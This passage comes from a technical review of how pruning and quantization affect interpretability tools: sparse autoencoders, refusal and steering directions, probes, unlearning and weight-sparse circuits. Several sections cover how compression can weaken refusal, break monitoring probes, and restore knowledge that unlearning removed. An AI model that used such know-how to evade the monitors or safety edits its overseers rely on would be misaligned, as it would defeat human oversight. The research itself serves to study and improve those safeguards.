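where x′ = x + δ and E₀ is the SAE's mean squared error on the original model. The inequality sets a ceiling. If the energy is small, the error can't rise much, but a large energy doesn't have to cause harm. Pruning might even move an activation to a place that the SAE reconstructs better. The ceiling also applies only to the total error, so it doesn't protect any particular feature.

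### Does the old SAE still work?

Gupte and colleagues pruned half the weights in four models, without retraining, and applied published SAEs unchanged. They scored the results with SAEBench, a public set of tests. One group of its scores measures reconstruction, including the share of variance explained (1 minus the FVU). Two others measure the effect of switching features off.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a shortcut, for example from texts in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. Switching off the ten SAE features most closely tied to gender should make the classifier rely more on profession. The score is 0 if this doesn't help and 1 if the classifier becomes as good as one trained without the bias.

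Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as reviews of books, electronics and household goods. If switching off the "books" features lowers the books classifier's accuracy by 30 points and the other two by 5 and 1, an average of 3, the effect is 30 − 3 = 27 points. A high score means the features affect their own class and little else.

Each cell below gives the score for the unpruned model, then for magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT:

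| Model | Variance explained | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.88 / 0.79 / 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.28 / 0.18 / 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.045 / 0.013 / 0.033 / 0.033 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.89 / 0.85 / 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.32 / 0.23 / 0.29 / 0.27 | 0.060 / 0.030 / 0.041 / 0.040 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.98 / 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.36 / 0.36 / 0.38 / 0.36 | 0.050 / 0.021 / 0.046 / 0.040 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.95 / 0.56 / 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.073 / 0.005 / 0.015 / 0.032 | 0.051 / 0.042 / 0.041 / 0.041 |

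On Gemma-2-2B, magnitude pruning lowered explained variance by a tenth, while the two intervention scores, SCR and TPP, fell by 36% and 71%. Gupte and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction is not enough to show that an SAE is reliable. The results on the two Gemma models support this conclusion. On Pythia-70M, however, reconstruction quality also fell sharply, so measuring it would have revealed a problem. On Mistral-7B, in averages over only three layers, magnitude pruning halved TPP but left SCR unchanged.

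Part of the contrast comes from how the scores are scaled. Another of the reconstruction scores is scaled like loss recovered, where 0 is the result of replacing the activation with zeros. That replacement ruins any model, so nearly every SAE scores close to 1. On Gemma-2-2B, magnitude pruning lowered this score only from 0.987 to 0.968, but the gap between the score and a perfect 1 grew to about two and a half times its original size.

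SCR and TPP depend on small classifiers that read the model's activations. These measures can show that an edit still removes the information about a concept, but not that the pruned model uses this information when it answers. Their scores also vary erratically from layer to layer. In Gemma-2-2B, magnitude pruning raised SCR in layers 21 to 23, and in layer 23 it rose from 0.39 to 0.43. Gupte and colleagues write that magnitude pruning came last on every measure in every layer, but their own layer-by-layer figures contradict this.

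### How much does perturbation energy explain?

The theory fits the largest difference well. On Gemma-2-2B, magnitude pruning produced about twice the energy of the other two methods and damaged the SAE's scores by far the most.

This explanation doesn't fit the smaller difference between Wanda and SparseGPT. The SAEs should work better after SparseGPT, which comes closest to minimizing ε² and had the lowest measured energy in early, middle and late layers. Yet they worked better after Wanda on eight of nine measures for Gemma-2-2B and seven of nine for Gemma-2-9B. SparseGPT did better on most measures only for the other two models. One possible reason is that ε² weights shifts in all directions equally, while shifts in some directions may harm an SAE less than shifts in others.

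The depth of the layer raises a similar problem. Gupte and colleagues report that the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B suffered most, although their own energy was the lowest:

| Layers | Energy under magnitude / Wanda / SparseGPT | Loss under magnitude: variance explained / SCR / TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 57.4 / 31.9 / 26.7 | 6% / 34% / 31% |
| 9–17 | 47.1 / 21.2 / 20.7 | 11% / 57% / 79% |
| 18–25 | 53.7 / 26.5 / 25.0 | 13% / 18% / 83% |

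Gupte and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up in the residual stream. That is reasonable, since the SAE reads the running sum of all earlier layers, while the energy describes one layer at a time. But accumulation alone would make the late layers the worst, and they are the worst on two of the three measures above. The evidence that the middle layers are especially weak comes largely from SCR. Gupte and colleagues suggest that late layers depend less on earlier ones, but they did not test this.

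They did use the pattern to design a pruning schedule for the same model. It removes 20% of the weights in the earliest layers, gradually more up to the middle, and 60% from there on. At an average sparsity of 50%, the schedule lowered perplexity from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT. They also claim it preserves SAE quality but report no SAE scores for it.

A more basic problem with the smoothness assumption is that it holds for ReLU but not for JumpReLU, which the Gemma SAEs use. JumpReLU sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1, an entry of 0.999 becomes 0 and an entry of 1.001 stays 1.001. An arbitrarily small change in the activation can therefore move the reconstruction by a fixed amount, so no finite L exists. TopK SAEs have the same problem when two entries near the cutoff swap places. Adding a term for features that cross their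 thresholds could repair the bound, but that term would depend on how many features are close to a threshold, so energy alone would no longer determine the damage. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the two Gemma models, though the theory is still a useful intuition with some experimental support.

### Is it better to reuse the SAE or retrain it?

An SAE is expensive to train, so a researcher who has one for the original model would like to keep it. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, compared the options on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B after Wanda had removed half of the weights. They reused the published SAE, trained a new one on the pruned model, or pruned the published SAE itself. On the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma, the results were:

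| SAE | Variance explained | Rise in the model's loss when the SAE's output replaces the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Published, reused unchanged | 0.867 | 0.11 |
| Published, 25% of its weights removed | 0.867 | 0.09 |
| Published, 50% removed | 0.828 | 0.17 |
| New, trained on the pruned model | 0.883 | 0.17 |

The new SAE reconstructed the activations slightly better but disturbed the model's predictions more. In a test of whether one can change a single attribute of a person or place, the new SAE did better on the country, continent and language of cities, while the old one did better on the birth country, field and gender of Nobel laureates. These results suggest that reusing the old SAE works nearly as well as training a new one.

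The new SAE may be worse only because it was trained less well, so the comparison doesn't show that retraining is pointless in principle. The paper has no control that would show how good the training recipe is, such as an SAE trained the same way on the unpruned Gemma. Its figures for MLP outputs are even less useful, because the column for the reused SAE apparently comes from a different set-up. The pruned model's loss without any SAE should be the same for all four options, but it is 5.06 in that column and 3.13 in the others.

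The 2025 paper treats higher feature absorption as better, while the 2026 paper treats lower as better. Absorption occurs when a general feature, such as "starts with S", fails to fire on "short" because a narrower feature for that word fires instead. The 2026 paper's reading makes more sense, since absorption makes the general feature unreliable. Under that reading, the new SAE did worse than the reused one on partial absorption in the residual stream (0.355 against 0.106) but better on complete absorption (0.001 against 0.102).

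Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili recommend pruning the published SAE as a low-compute substitute for retraining. The unpruned SAE did about as well, so the main benefit of pruning it is a smaller file. On GPT-2 small, they could remove up to 90% of the SAE's weights with only a slight rise in reconstruction error for MLP outputs and the residual stream, and in some layers the SAE still did well with 99% removed. A few large components probably dominate the reconstruction error in those layers, as they may in Gemma 3, because it seems unlikely that a dictionary missing 99% of its weights still describes thousands of distinct features.

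### Can an SAE work on a broken model?

At 50% sparsity with uniform pruning, Gemma-2-2B had a perplexity of 212 after Wanda and 141 after SparseGPT, while its SAE still explained about 85% of the variance. Those perplexities suggest a badly damaged model, but they don't establish how much it had lost, because Gupte and colleagues give neither the unpruned model's perplexity nor the name of the test text. Other results for the same model, method and sparsity vary widely. The loss of 3.125 in the 2025 paper corresponds to a perplexity of about 23, while Borobia and colleagues measured 904, in a test where even the unpruned model scored 410. They suspect that their short context of 256 tokens and a missing start token could have contributed. A missing start token may also have spoiled Duan's baseline.

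Gemma 3 1B is a clearer case. After Wanda removed half of its weights, its perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020, but the published SAE's FVU rose only from 0.011 to 0.024, and the average number of active features per token went from 11.4 to 11.0. An engineer could not tell from these two SAE statistics alone that the model could no longer predict text. Borobia and colleagues nevertheless recommend published SAEs for Wanda-pruned models up to 50% sparsity. Their advice is sound in the narrow sense that the SAE still reconstructs the activations, but this model has little behavior left to interpret.

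The perplexities also contradict Borobia and colleagues' statement that Wanda consistently beats magnitude pruning. On Gemma 3 at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity, Wanda's perplexity was two to three times that of magnitude pruning. Wanda did far better in Sun and colleagues' experiments and in Borobia and colleagues' own tests of Llama, so the Gemma 3 results may reflect a fault in how they applied it.

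### Do the features reappear in a new SAE?

Both papers by the Gupte group leave open whether the pruned model has the same features, because a frozen SAE can only look for the old ones in their old directions, and the 2025 paper did not match the new SAE's features to the old. Borobia and colleagues did. They trained TopK SAEs on one middle layer of three models before and after pruning, and counted the surviving features by mutual-nearest-neighbour matching with a cutoff of 0.7. Perplexities are in brackets:

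| Model (unpruned perplexity) | Sparsity | Survival under magnitude | Survival under Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (64) | 20% | 73% (94) | 84% (286) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30% | 52% (333) | 67% (822) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 60% | 1% (over a million) | 17% (110,751) |
| Gemma 2 2B (410) | 30% | 21% (2,359) | 79% (489) |
| Llama 3.2 1B (18) | 50% | 51% (2,583) | 71% (53) |

Fewer features survive as sparsity increases, and Wanda preserves more of them in every row. But feature survival is a poor guide to whether the model still works. In Gemma 3 at 20% and 30% sparsity, the version with more surviving features predicted text worse. In Llama, half of the features apparently survived magnitude pruning that raised perplexity from 18 to over 2,500.

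These survival rates are probably much too high, because the SAEs on the original and pruned models apparently shared a seed. Borobia and colleagues state only that comparisons between conditions use seed 0 as the reference, which suggests that both SAEs had seed 0. They argue that rates of 50% to 80% must reflect the model, since they are 18 to 29 times the agreement between SAEs with different seeds, but that is the wrong baseline if both SAEs had the same seed.

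Two SAEs trained with different seeds on the unpruned Gemma 3 shared 2.7% of their features. Yet 73% of features matched between an SAE trained on the original model and one trained after magnitude pruning at 20% sparsity. Pruning the model should not make two SAEs agree more than they would if both were trained on the unpruned model, so something besides the model must link the matching pair. The most obvious explanation is that they started from the same random weights. If so, the gap between 2.7% and 73% mostly shows the effect of sharing a seed.

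The training set-up would have strengthened this effect. The SAEs were trained on 1.5 million distinct tokens, repeated many times. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, even 5 million were far too few to produce stable features, so these dictionaries probably still depended heavily on their starting weights.

Borobia and colleagues published their code, which should show whether the seed fixes the starting weights. A more informative check would be to match the seed-0 SAE from the original model with the seed-1 SAE from the pruned one. This would need no new training, because they already have three to five SAEs for each condition. If pruning at 20% changes little, the result should be close to the unpruned baseline of 2.7%, and any shortfall would be an estimate of the damage. The estimate would be crude, however, because the baseline is so near zero. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible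 Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues estimate the probability that a feature similar to a given one reappears in an independently trained SAE. A pruning study could avoid the low baseline by using these estimates to follow only the features that reliably reappear without pruning.

Wanda's advantage over magnitude pruning is still credible, even though the percentages in the table can't be read as the share of features that a model kept. If all the SAEs started from the same weights, the differences between them come from the models' activations, and training on a Wanda-pruned model's activations evidently changed the resulting SAE less than training on a magnitude-pruned model's. The frozen-SAE results, which involve no seed, agree with this. On Gemma 2 at 30% sparsity, the published SAE's FVU was 0.267 before pruning, 0.283 after Wanda and 0.369 after magnitude pruning.

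### Do rare features outlast common ones?

Borobia and colleagues found that rare features survive pruning better than common ones. They sorted the features into five equal groups by how often they fired in the original model. On Gemma 3 with 30% magnitude pruning, 76% of the rarest group survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent group. On Llama with 30% Wanda pruning, the figures were 96% and 57%. In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most frequent, and in four more it nearly did. They suggest that common features are easily damaged because they share weights with many others, while rare ones depend on a few specialized weights that pruning tends to spare.

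A shared seed would produce the same pattern without any such difference in the model. A TopK SAE with K = 64 updates only the 64 features that are active on a given token, so a rare feature receives few updates and stays closer to its random starting direction. If two SAEs start from identical weights, their rare features will match because neither has moved far, whatever the model has learned. This could also explain how 77% of the rarest features appeared to survive in the Llama model whose perplexity was above 2,500. The training procedure weakens this explanation somewhat, because every 2,000 steps it reinitialized features that never fired. Repeating the comparison with different seeds would distinguish the two explanations, since the advantage of rare features should largely disappear if it came from their starting weights.

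Duan used frozen SAEs, which avoids the seed problem, and also found that rarer features did better, but couldn't separate rarity from strength. Borobia and colleagues conclude from their result that a safety-relevant feature is much more likely to survive pruning if it is rare, but this conclusion is not yet reliable enough to act on.

The ablation test found that surviving features mattered no more to the model than lost ones, but this result also needs caution. In the unpruned Gemma 3, the average KL divergence was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched. The corresponding averages were 0.907 and 0.896 for one of the other two models, and 0.497 and 0.498 for the other.

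Such close agreement suggests that the SAE's own errors hid the effect of removing single features. Each figure includes those errors in full, and these SAEs missed 36% to 41% of the variance in the unpruned models. Removing one feature out of thousands adds very little to that. In Gemma 3, only 64 of 9,216 features were active on each token, so the average feature would have been active at the final position, where the KL divergence was measured, in fewer than one of the 64 test prompts. It could still have affected the output through earlier positions, but that effect would be too small to detect in the total. A better test would change only the feature's own contribution and use prompts that activate the feature. Without such a test, the link between a feature's survival and its importance is unknown.

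Borobia and colleagues also take the same figures as a sign that Gemma 3 spreads information over more features after pruning, because its average KL divergence fell from 0.695 to 0.268 after 30% Wanda pruning. On Llama, it rose from 0.497 to 0.565. If reconstruction error dominates these figures, the changes mainly reflect how sensitive each model's predictions were to that error.

### What happened in pruned image models?

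Researchers studied pruning and interpretability in image models before SAEs became common. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) examined the units of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Each unit responds to some pattern anywhere in the image. They compared the parts of an image where a unit fired strongly with the parts people had labeled with a concept, such as a dog, a texture or a kitchen. They counted a unit as interpretable if, for some concept, the overlap between the two was more than 5% of the total area they covered.

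In each round, they removed the fifth of the remaining weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until fewer than 17% of the weights were left, and it began to fall at roughly the same point as accuracy. Objects and scenes disappeared more readily than simpler concepts. With 11% of the weights left, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those recognized the same concept as before, so roughly 56% of the originally interpretable units had kept their concept.

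That is far better than a language model does after losing so many weights at once, but the language-model studies pruned once and did not retrain, whereas Frankle and Bau's networks could relearn their concepts. Their networks also restarted each time from the original network's early weights, so some of the agreement between old and new units may come from this shared start, as it probably does for SAEs with the same seed. Retraining the *unpruned* network from the same point would have shown how much of the agreement the shared start explains.

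Frankle and Bau considered whether pruning would make the network easier to interpret by removing unnecessary weights, but they found no improvement. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision transformer, where pruning made the weights more modular but not the computation.

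## Do the directions used to monitor and steer models survive compression?

Researchers often monitor or steer a model with a single direction, which they can compute from labeled examples without an SAE. Rounding the weights to 8 bits turns such a direction by a few degrees, and rounding them to 4 bits usually turns it by less than 20 degrees. Pruning half of the weights can change it much more, but the main study of this compared directions from different parts of the model, which exaggerates the change.

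### How researchers compute and use a direction

To find a direction for refusal, a researcher runs the model on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and records the residual stream at one layer and token position. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

This difference-of-means direction can serve as a steering vector. Adding a multiple of it to an activation x while the model runs,

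x′ = x + αr

pushes the model towards refusing. With a strength α of 1, the average harmless activation moves to where the average harmful one was.

A probe is a small classifier that reads an activation without changing it. A linear probe computes

s = w · x + b

and reports the concept if s is positive. The weights w can be the difference of means or come from training, for example by logistic regression.

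Compression can break an old probe without changing the steering vector, so close agreement between the old and new directions doesn't guarantee that the old probe still works. If compression shifts every activation by the same amount d, both averages shift by d and their difference r stays the same, but the old probe's score changes by w · d on every input. If the probe used to give +1 to harmful requests and −1 to harmless ones, and w · d is 1.5, the scores become +2.5 and +0.5, and the probe flags everything. Resetting b would fix this, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

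### Refusal after quantization and pruning

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared refusal directions in the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B before and after compression. They computed a candidate direction for each layer and each token position after the instruction, then kept the one that most strongly controlled refusal on held-out requests. In every compressed model they tested, changing the activations along a single direction was enough to change whether the model refused.

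Chhabra and Khalili used Wanda to prune half of the weights, with two kinds of sample text. One was Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions from which they excluded safety-related ones. The other, Align, contains harmful requests that Llama-2 had declined, along with the model's replies. The last column below is the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, averaged over four test conditions.

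| Model | Compression | Best layer | Token position | Cosine with the original direction | Not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | none | 14 | last | – | 13% |
| | LLM.int8() | 14 | last | 0.996 | – |
| | AWQ | 14 | last | 0.996 | – |
| | Wanda, Alpaca | 14 | fifth from last | 0.539 | 19% |
| | Wanda, Align | 12 | fifth from last | 0.351 | 14% |
| | Magnitude | 12 | fifth from last | 0.337 | 36% |
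| Llama-3 | none | 12 | fifth from last | – | 3% |
| | LLM.int8() | 12 | fifth from last | 0.990 | – |
| | AWQ | 12 | fifth from last | 0.994 | – |
| | Wanda, Alpaca | 12 | fifth from last | 0.902 | 10% |
| | Wanda, Align | 13 | fifth from last | 0.732 | 5% |

Quantization left the best layer and position unchanged and rotated the direction by at most about 8 degrees. These may all be 8-bit results, because Chhabra and Khalili give a compression rate of 50% for every method, although AWQ normally stores weights in 4 bits. For the unpruned Llama-3, they list the last token in one row and the fifth from last in the others, so it is unclear whether the position moved in the Align version.

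The low cosines for pruned Llama-2 are hard to interpret. Each compares a direction from the last token with one from four tokens earlier, and two of them also compare different layers. Directions from those positions and layers might differ just as much in the unpruned model, but Chhabra and Khalili don't give that baseline. A change in the best position also doesn't show that the mechanism moved, because a little damage could reverse the order of two candidates that were almost equally good before pruning. Llama-3 with Alpaca is the only pruned model whose layer and position both clearly stayed the same, and its cosine is 0.902.

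### Does the shift explain why refusal weakens?

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that pruned models refuse less reliably than quantized ones because the direction changed. Llama-3 pruned with Alpaca is consistent with this explanation. Its direction stayed at the same layer and position but changed by about 26 degrees, and the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse rose from 3% to 10%.

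The comparison between the two versions of Wanda is a bigger problem for the explanation. In both models, Align produced a lower cosine than Alpaca but preserved refusal better, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Align did better in seven of the eight comparisons (two models under four conditions) and tied in the eighth, though the individual differences are small and there were only 100 test requests.

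The choice of sample text is a simpler explanation. Wanda keeps weights that receive strong inputs on that text. With Align, these include the weights used when the model refuses, but with Alpaca, those refusal weights may look unimportant. Pruning with Align could therefore preserve refusal in a slightly different form, while pruning with Alpaca could weaken it where it originally was.

Magnitude pruning produced the lowest cosine and the weakest refusal, but it also did the most general damage. On five ordinary benchmarks, the magnitude-pruned Llama-2 averaged 54%, compared with 60% and 61% for the two Wanda versions. Chhabra and Khalili detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so incoherent text counted as a failure to refuse. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 study of models that also take images, counted incoherent answers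 separately. It still found that refusal changed sharply between 30% and 50% Wanda sparsity and was better preserved under NF4 quantization, so quantization's advantage probably isn't just a result of how refusals are counted.

The evidence also lacks a comparison group. Chhabra and Khalili measured the loss of refusal only in models whose direction had changed, and relied on earlier work for the claim that quantized models stay safer. Their best causal evidence is a repair. At the original direction's layer, they changed the matrices that write to the residual stream:

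W′ = W + α r rᵀ W

If r has length 1, this amplifies the layer's existing output along the original direction by a fraction α, here 1% or 2%. The rate of failed refusals fell by 10% to 41% in 16 of 20 tests, with little effect on the ordinary benchmarks. At least one figure must be wrong, though, because a single failure in 100 requests can't fall by 18%. If the repair works as intended, the pruned models still respond to the original direction, which suggests that pruning weakened the old mechanism more than it replaced it. Amplifying a random direction by the same amount would be a useful control.

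Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some kinds of refusal involve additional directions, so a compressed model could keep the main direction and still lose part of the behavior.

### Can one reuse a steering vector?

In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) steered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards longer or shorter reasoning, and three of them also towards a different sentiment. They computed each steering vector from the same examples with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit (NF4) weights. The 8-bit vectors had cosines of 0.989 to 0.998 with the 16-bit ones, and the NF4 vectors had cosines of 0.945 to 0.990, so the largest change in direction was about 19 degrees.

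The vectors also had similar effects at roughly the same strengths at all three precisions. Steering toward longer reasoning lengthened it gradually as the strength increased, until the models ran on without stopping. Steering toward shorter reasoning cut it by only 12% to 30% before the models abruptly produced nothing.

Bhandari and Wade then compared how much the sentiment vectors reduced mathematical accuracy at each precision, using steering strengths that had the same effect on sentiment. In the pooled results, the loss at 8 bits was within 3 percentage points of the loss at 16 bits. The NF4 result was too uncertain to show whether the same was true. Before any steering, Mistral-7B scored 54.5% on the GSM8K problems at 16 bits and 36.5% in NF4, so a model can lose a third of its accuracy on a task while its steering direction survives.

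They recomputed the vector at each precision, so their results don't show whether the 16-bit vector works in a quantized model. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B. The vector was the difference between mean activations on non-toxic and toxic comments, and Makarov scored the toxicity of the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. At full precision and a steering strength of 3, the average score fell from 0.167 to 0.025 on Gemma and from 0.213 to 0.050 on Granite.

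NF4 quantization moved the recomputed vector by 11% to 13% of its length, so its cosine with the original vector was at least 0.99. By Makarov's estimates, computing the vector from an entirely new set of comments would move it at least two thirds as far. Much of the apparent damage from quantization is therefore no larger than the vector's ordinary uncertainty.

Carrying the full-precision vector over to the NF4 model worked about as well as recomputing it. The difference in toxicity was never statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the 95% intervals rule out an increase of more than 14% of the toxicity that remains after steering the full-precision model. For Gemma at a steering strength of 3, that upper limit is 0.0035. A more elaborate method, which steers each token differently based on 32 clusters of activations, also transferred without a significant loss.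 These results are encouraging for reuse, but they cover two small models and one behavior. Steering this strongly also raised perplexity by about a third even before quantization.

### Do probes give the same verdicts?

A probe's average accuracy can hide changes in how it classifies individual inputs. If ten correct classifications become wrong and ten wrong ones become correct, accuracy stays the same. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found that changes in accuracy understated the number of changed classifications by a factor of two to nine.

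Khatri trained 768 probes for sentiment and spam on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. He then applied the probes to the same models running in other number formats (32 or 16 bits) or processing a different number of texts at once, which slightly changes the rounding. The probes were stable on identical text, where only 0.076% of their classifications changed. When the models generated the text themselves, the two runs sometimes produced different words. Classifications changed 12.9% of the time where the words differed and 0.12% to 0.15% of the time where they matched.

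Changing how many texts are processed at once disturbs activations much less than weight quantization does. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, it typically moved activations by about 1%, whereas NF4 moved average activations by 7% to 11% in Makarov's models. To test an old probe on quantized weights, one should first give both models identical text and count how many of the probe's verdicts change, because a change in what the model writes would otherwise look like a failure of the probe. One should then repeat the test on text that each model generates.

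### Do quantized models still represent what is true?

In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) looked for a truth signal inside the 16-bit and 4-bit AWQ versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They gave both versions statements such as "The city of Jilin is in China", drawn from six topics. They trained probes to recognize true statements on five topics and tested them on the sixth. In the upper layers of both versions, the probes were close to 100% accurate, even when the prompt told the model to lie and it answered falsely.

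Fu and colleagues apparently trained separate probes for each version of the model. As with a retrained SAE, their results show that the quantized model still represents the distinction, but not that a probe trained on the 16-bit model would detect it or that the quantized model uses it when answering.

Misleading prompts swayed the 16-bit models as well as the quantized ones, which the paper's abstract describes as easily swayed. Most 4-bit versions judged simple statements nearly as well as the originals. Llama's accuracy on affirmative statements fell from 97.2% to 95.1% with AWQ and to 96.8% with GPTQ. On statements joined by "and", Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 73.7% with AWQ but rose to 93.4% with GPTQ.

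Two 2-bit versions of Llama, which differ in how they encode the weights, were tested on negated statements. One scored 92.0%, close to the original model's 93.2%, and the other scored 49.4%, about as good as guessing. Fu and colleagues name the wrong version as the weaker one in their text, as their table shows. Probing the version that scored 49.4% would be more informative than probing the 4-bit model, because it could show whether the truth signal had disappeared or the model had stopped using it.

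### A small edit can disappear when the weights are rounded

All these directions come from models shaped by long training. A behavior that depends on a small, late change to the weights may be more fragile. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to make it forget certain texts. With unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before quantization, and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

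Their explanation is that these methods change the weights so little that the edited and original weights often round to the same value. With a 4-bit step of 0.1, an original weight of 0.32 and an edited weight of 0.34 both become 0.3. The steps at 8 bits are much finer, so the two weights stay distinct. Khan and Sohel (2026) likewise found in *DurableUn* that 8-bit rounding was harmless but 4-bit rounding restored forgotten content.

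Rounding to the same value is probably only part of the explanation. If rounding levels are 0.1 apart and an edit adds 0.02 to many weights spread evenly between them, about a fifth of the weights cross a boundary and move by 0.1. The average change is still 0.02, but rounding replaces many small, coordinated changes with fewer, larger ones. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) proposes a complementary explanation, that the edited model forgets only within a narrow range of weights and rounding pushes it out of that range.

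On either account, an audit of the edited model at 16 bits may be correct and still not hold for its 4-bit copy. Chhabra and Khalili's repair of pruned models is also a small change to the weights, so rounding a repaired model to 4 bits could undo it.

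## Are models trained with few non-zero weights easier to interpret?

Models trained with nearly all their weights held at zero seem to have simpler circuits than dense models of equal ability, but the main method for extracting these circuits can return ones that the model doesn't use. Sparse training limits the weights while the model is still learning, so the model can learn computations that need few connections. Pruning instead removes weights from a finished model whose computation is already spread over all of them. A sparsely trained model has no dense original whose features it could preserve, so its circuits explain a dense model only if the two work in the same way.

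### How does one train a sparse model and find its circuits?

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe transformers they trained at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer over the first half of training. Zeroed weights still received updates, so a weight could be kept again if an update made it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

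Rotating a sparse model's residual stream would fill its weight matrices with nonzero entries, so the model is tied to particular coordinates in a way a dense model is not. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates, which discourages spreading one concept over many of them.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Their circuits are much finer-grained than the Mary-and-John circuit, whose nodes are whole attention heads. In their circuits, a node is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual coordinate. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

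To extract a circuit, they froze the model's weights and trained an on/off mask for each node. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text, which is mean ablation. The masks minimize

task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

where the constant c sets the price of a node. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth curve in its place. The result is the smallest circuit found with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

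The main comparison used a sparse and a dense model that predicted Python code equally well and were then pruned to the same task loss. On average, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Removing a circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Part of the sixteenfold difference may come from counting edges. If 50 nodes feed 50 others in a dense model, nearly all 2,500 weights between them are nonzero and count as edges, even if most matter little. The same nodes in a sparse model might have 100 edges. Counting nodes avoids this problem. Drori (2026) counted nodes in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of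 the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was modest.

### How does a sparse model close a string?

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. If the code contains `print("hello`, the model must continue with `")`, not `')`. In the first MLP layer, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. The "quote detector" is positive for both kinds of mark, while the "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

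A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The key k determines how much attention each earlier token j receives, and the value v is what the head copies from it:

aⱼ = exp(q kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(q kₘ)

output = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

The query at the last token is nearly constant, so the head always attends to a quotation mark. Suppose the opening mark receives 90% of the attention, with a value of +2 if it is double and −2 if it is single, and the values elsewhere are near zero. The output is then about +1.8 or −1.8, and its sign determines which closing mark becomes more likely.

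Gao and colleagues used the whole training text to check the claim about the query. Replacing the query with a constant harmed the model less than a fifth as much as removing it. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the other 32 may be used for different tasks.

Gao and colleagues used another of their circuits to make two testable predictions about the model's errors. The circuit selects `]` or `]]` to close a list. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. The average falls as a list grows, so the model should wrongly close very long nested lists with `]`. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it wrongly close a flat list with `]]`. Both predictions were correct, and Gao and colleagues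 confirmed the long-list failure in the full, unpruned model.

Gao and colleagues chose these tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of manual work. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace such a circuit without examples of the task.

### What does the simplicity cost?

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect sparse models to reach the abilities of the best dense ones. Within the sizes they could train, ability and interpretability changed as follows:

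| Change to the sparse model | Prediction of text | Task circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | worse | smaller |
| Greater total size, same number of nonzero weights | better | smaller |
| More training text | better | generally larger |

The total size includes the zero weights. In a larger model, the same number of nonzero weights can go in more places, and each neuron has fewer of them, which may be why both measures improve. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For comparison, GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters.

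### Can a circuit be readable but wrong?

The pruning method rewards any set of nodes that performs the task, even if the full model performs it differently. Drori trained sparse models on simple English stories and extracted circuits for three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, "him" or "her" in a simplified Mary-and-John sentence, and a period or question mark to end a sentence. The circuits looked interpretable, but four kinds of evidence suggested that some were unfaithful.

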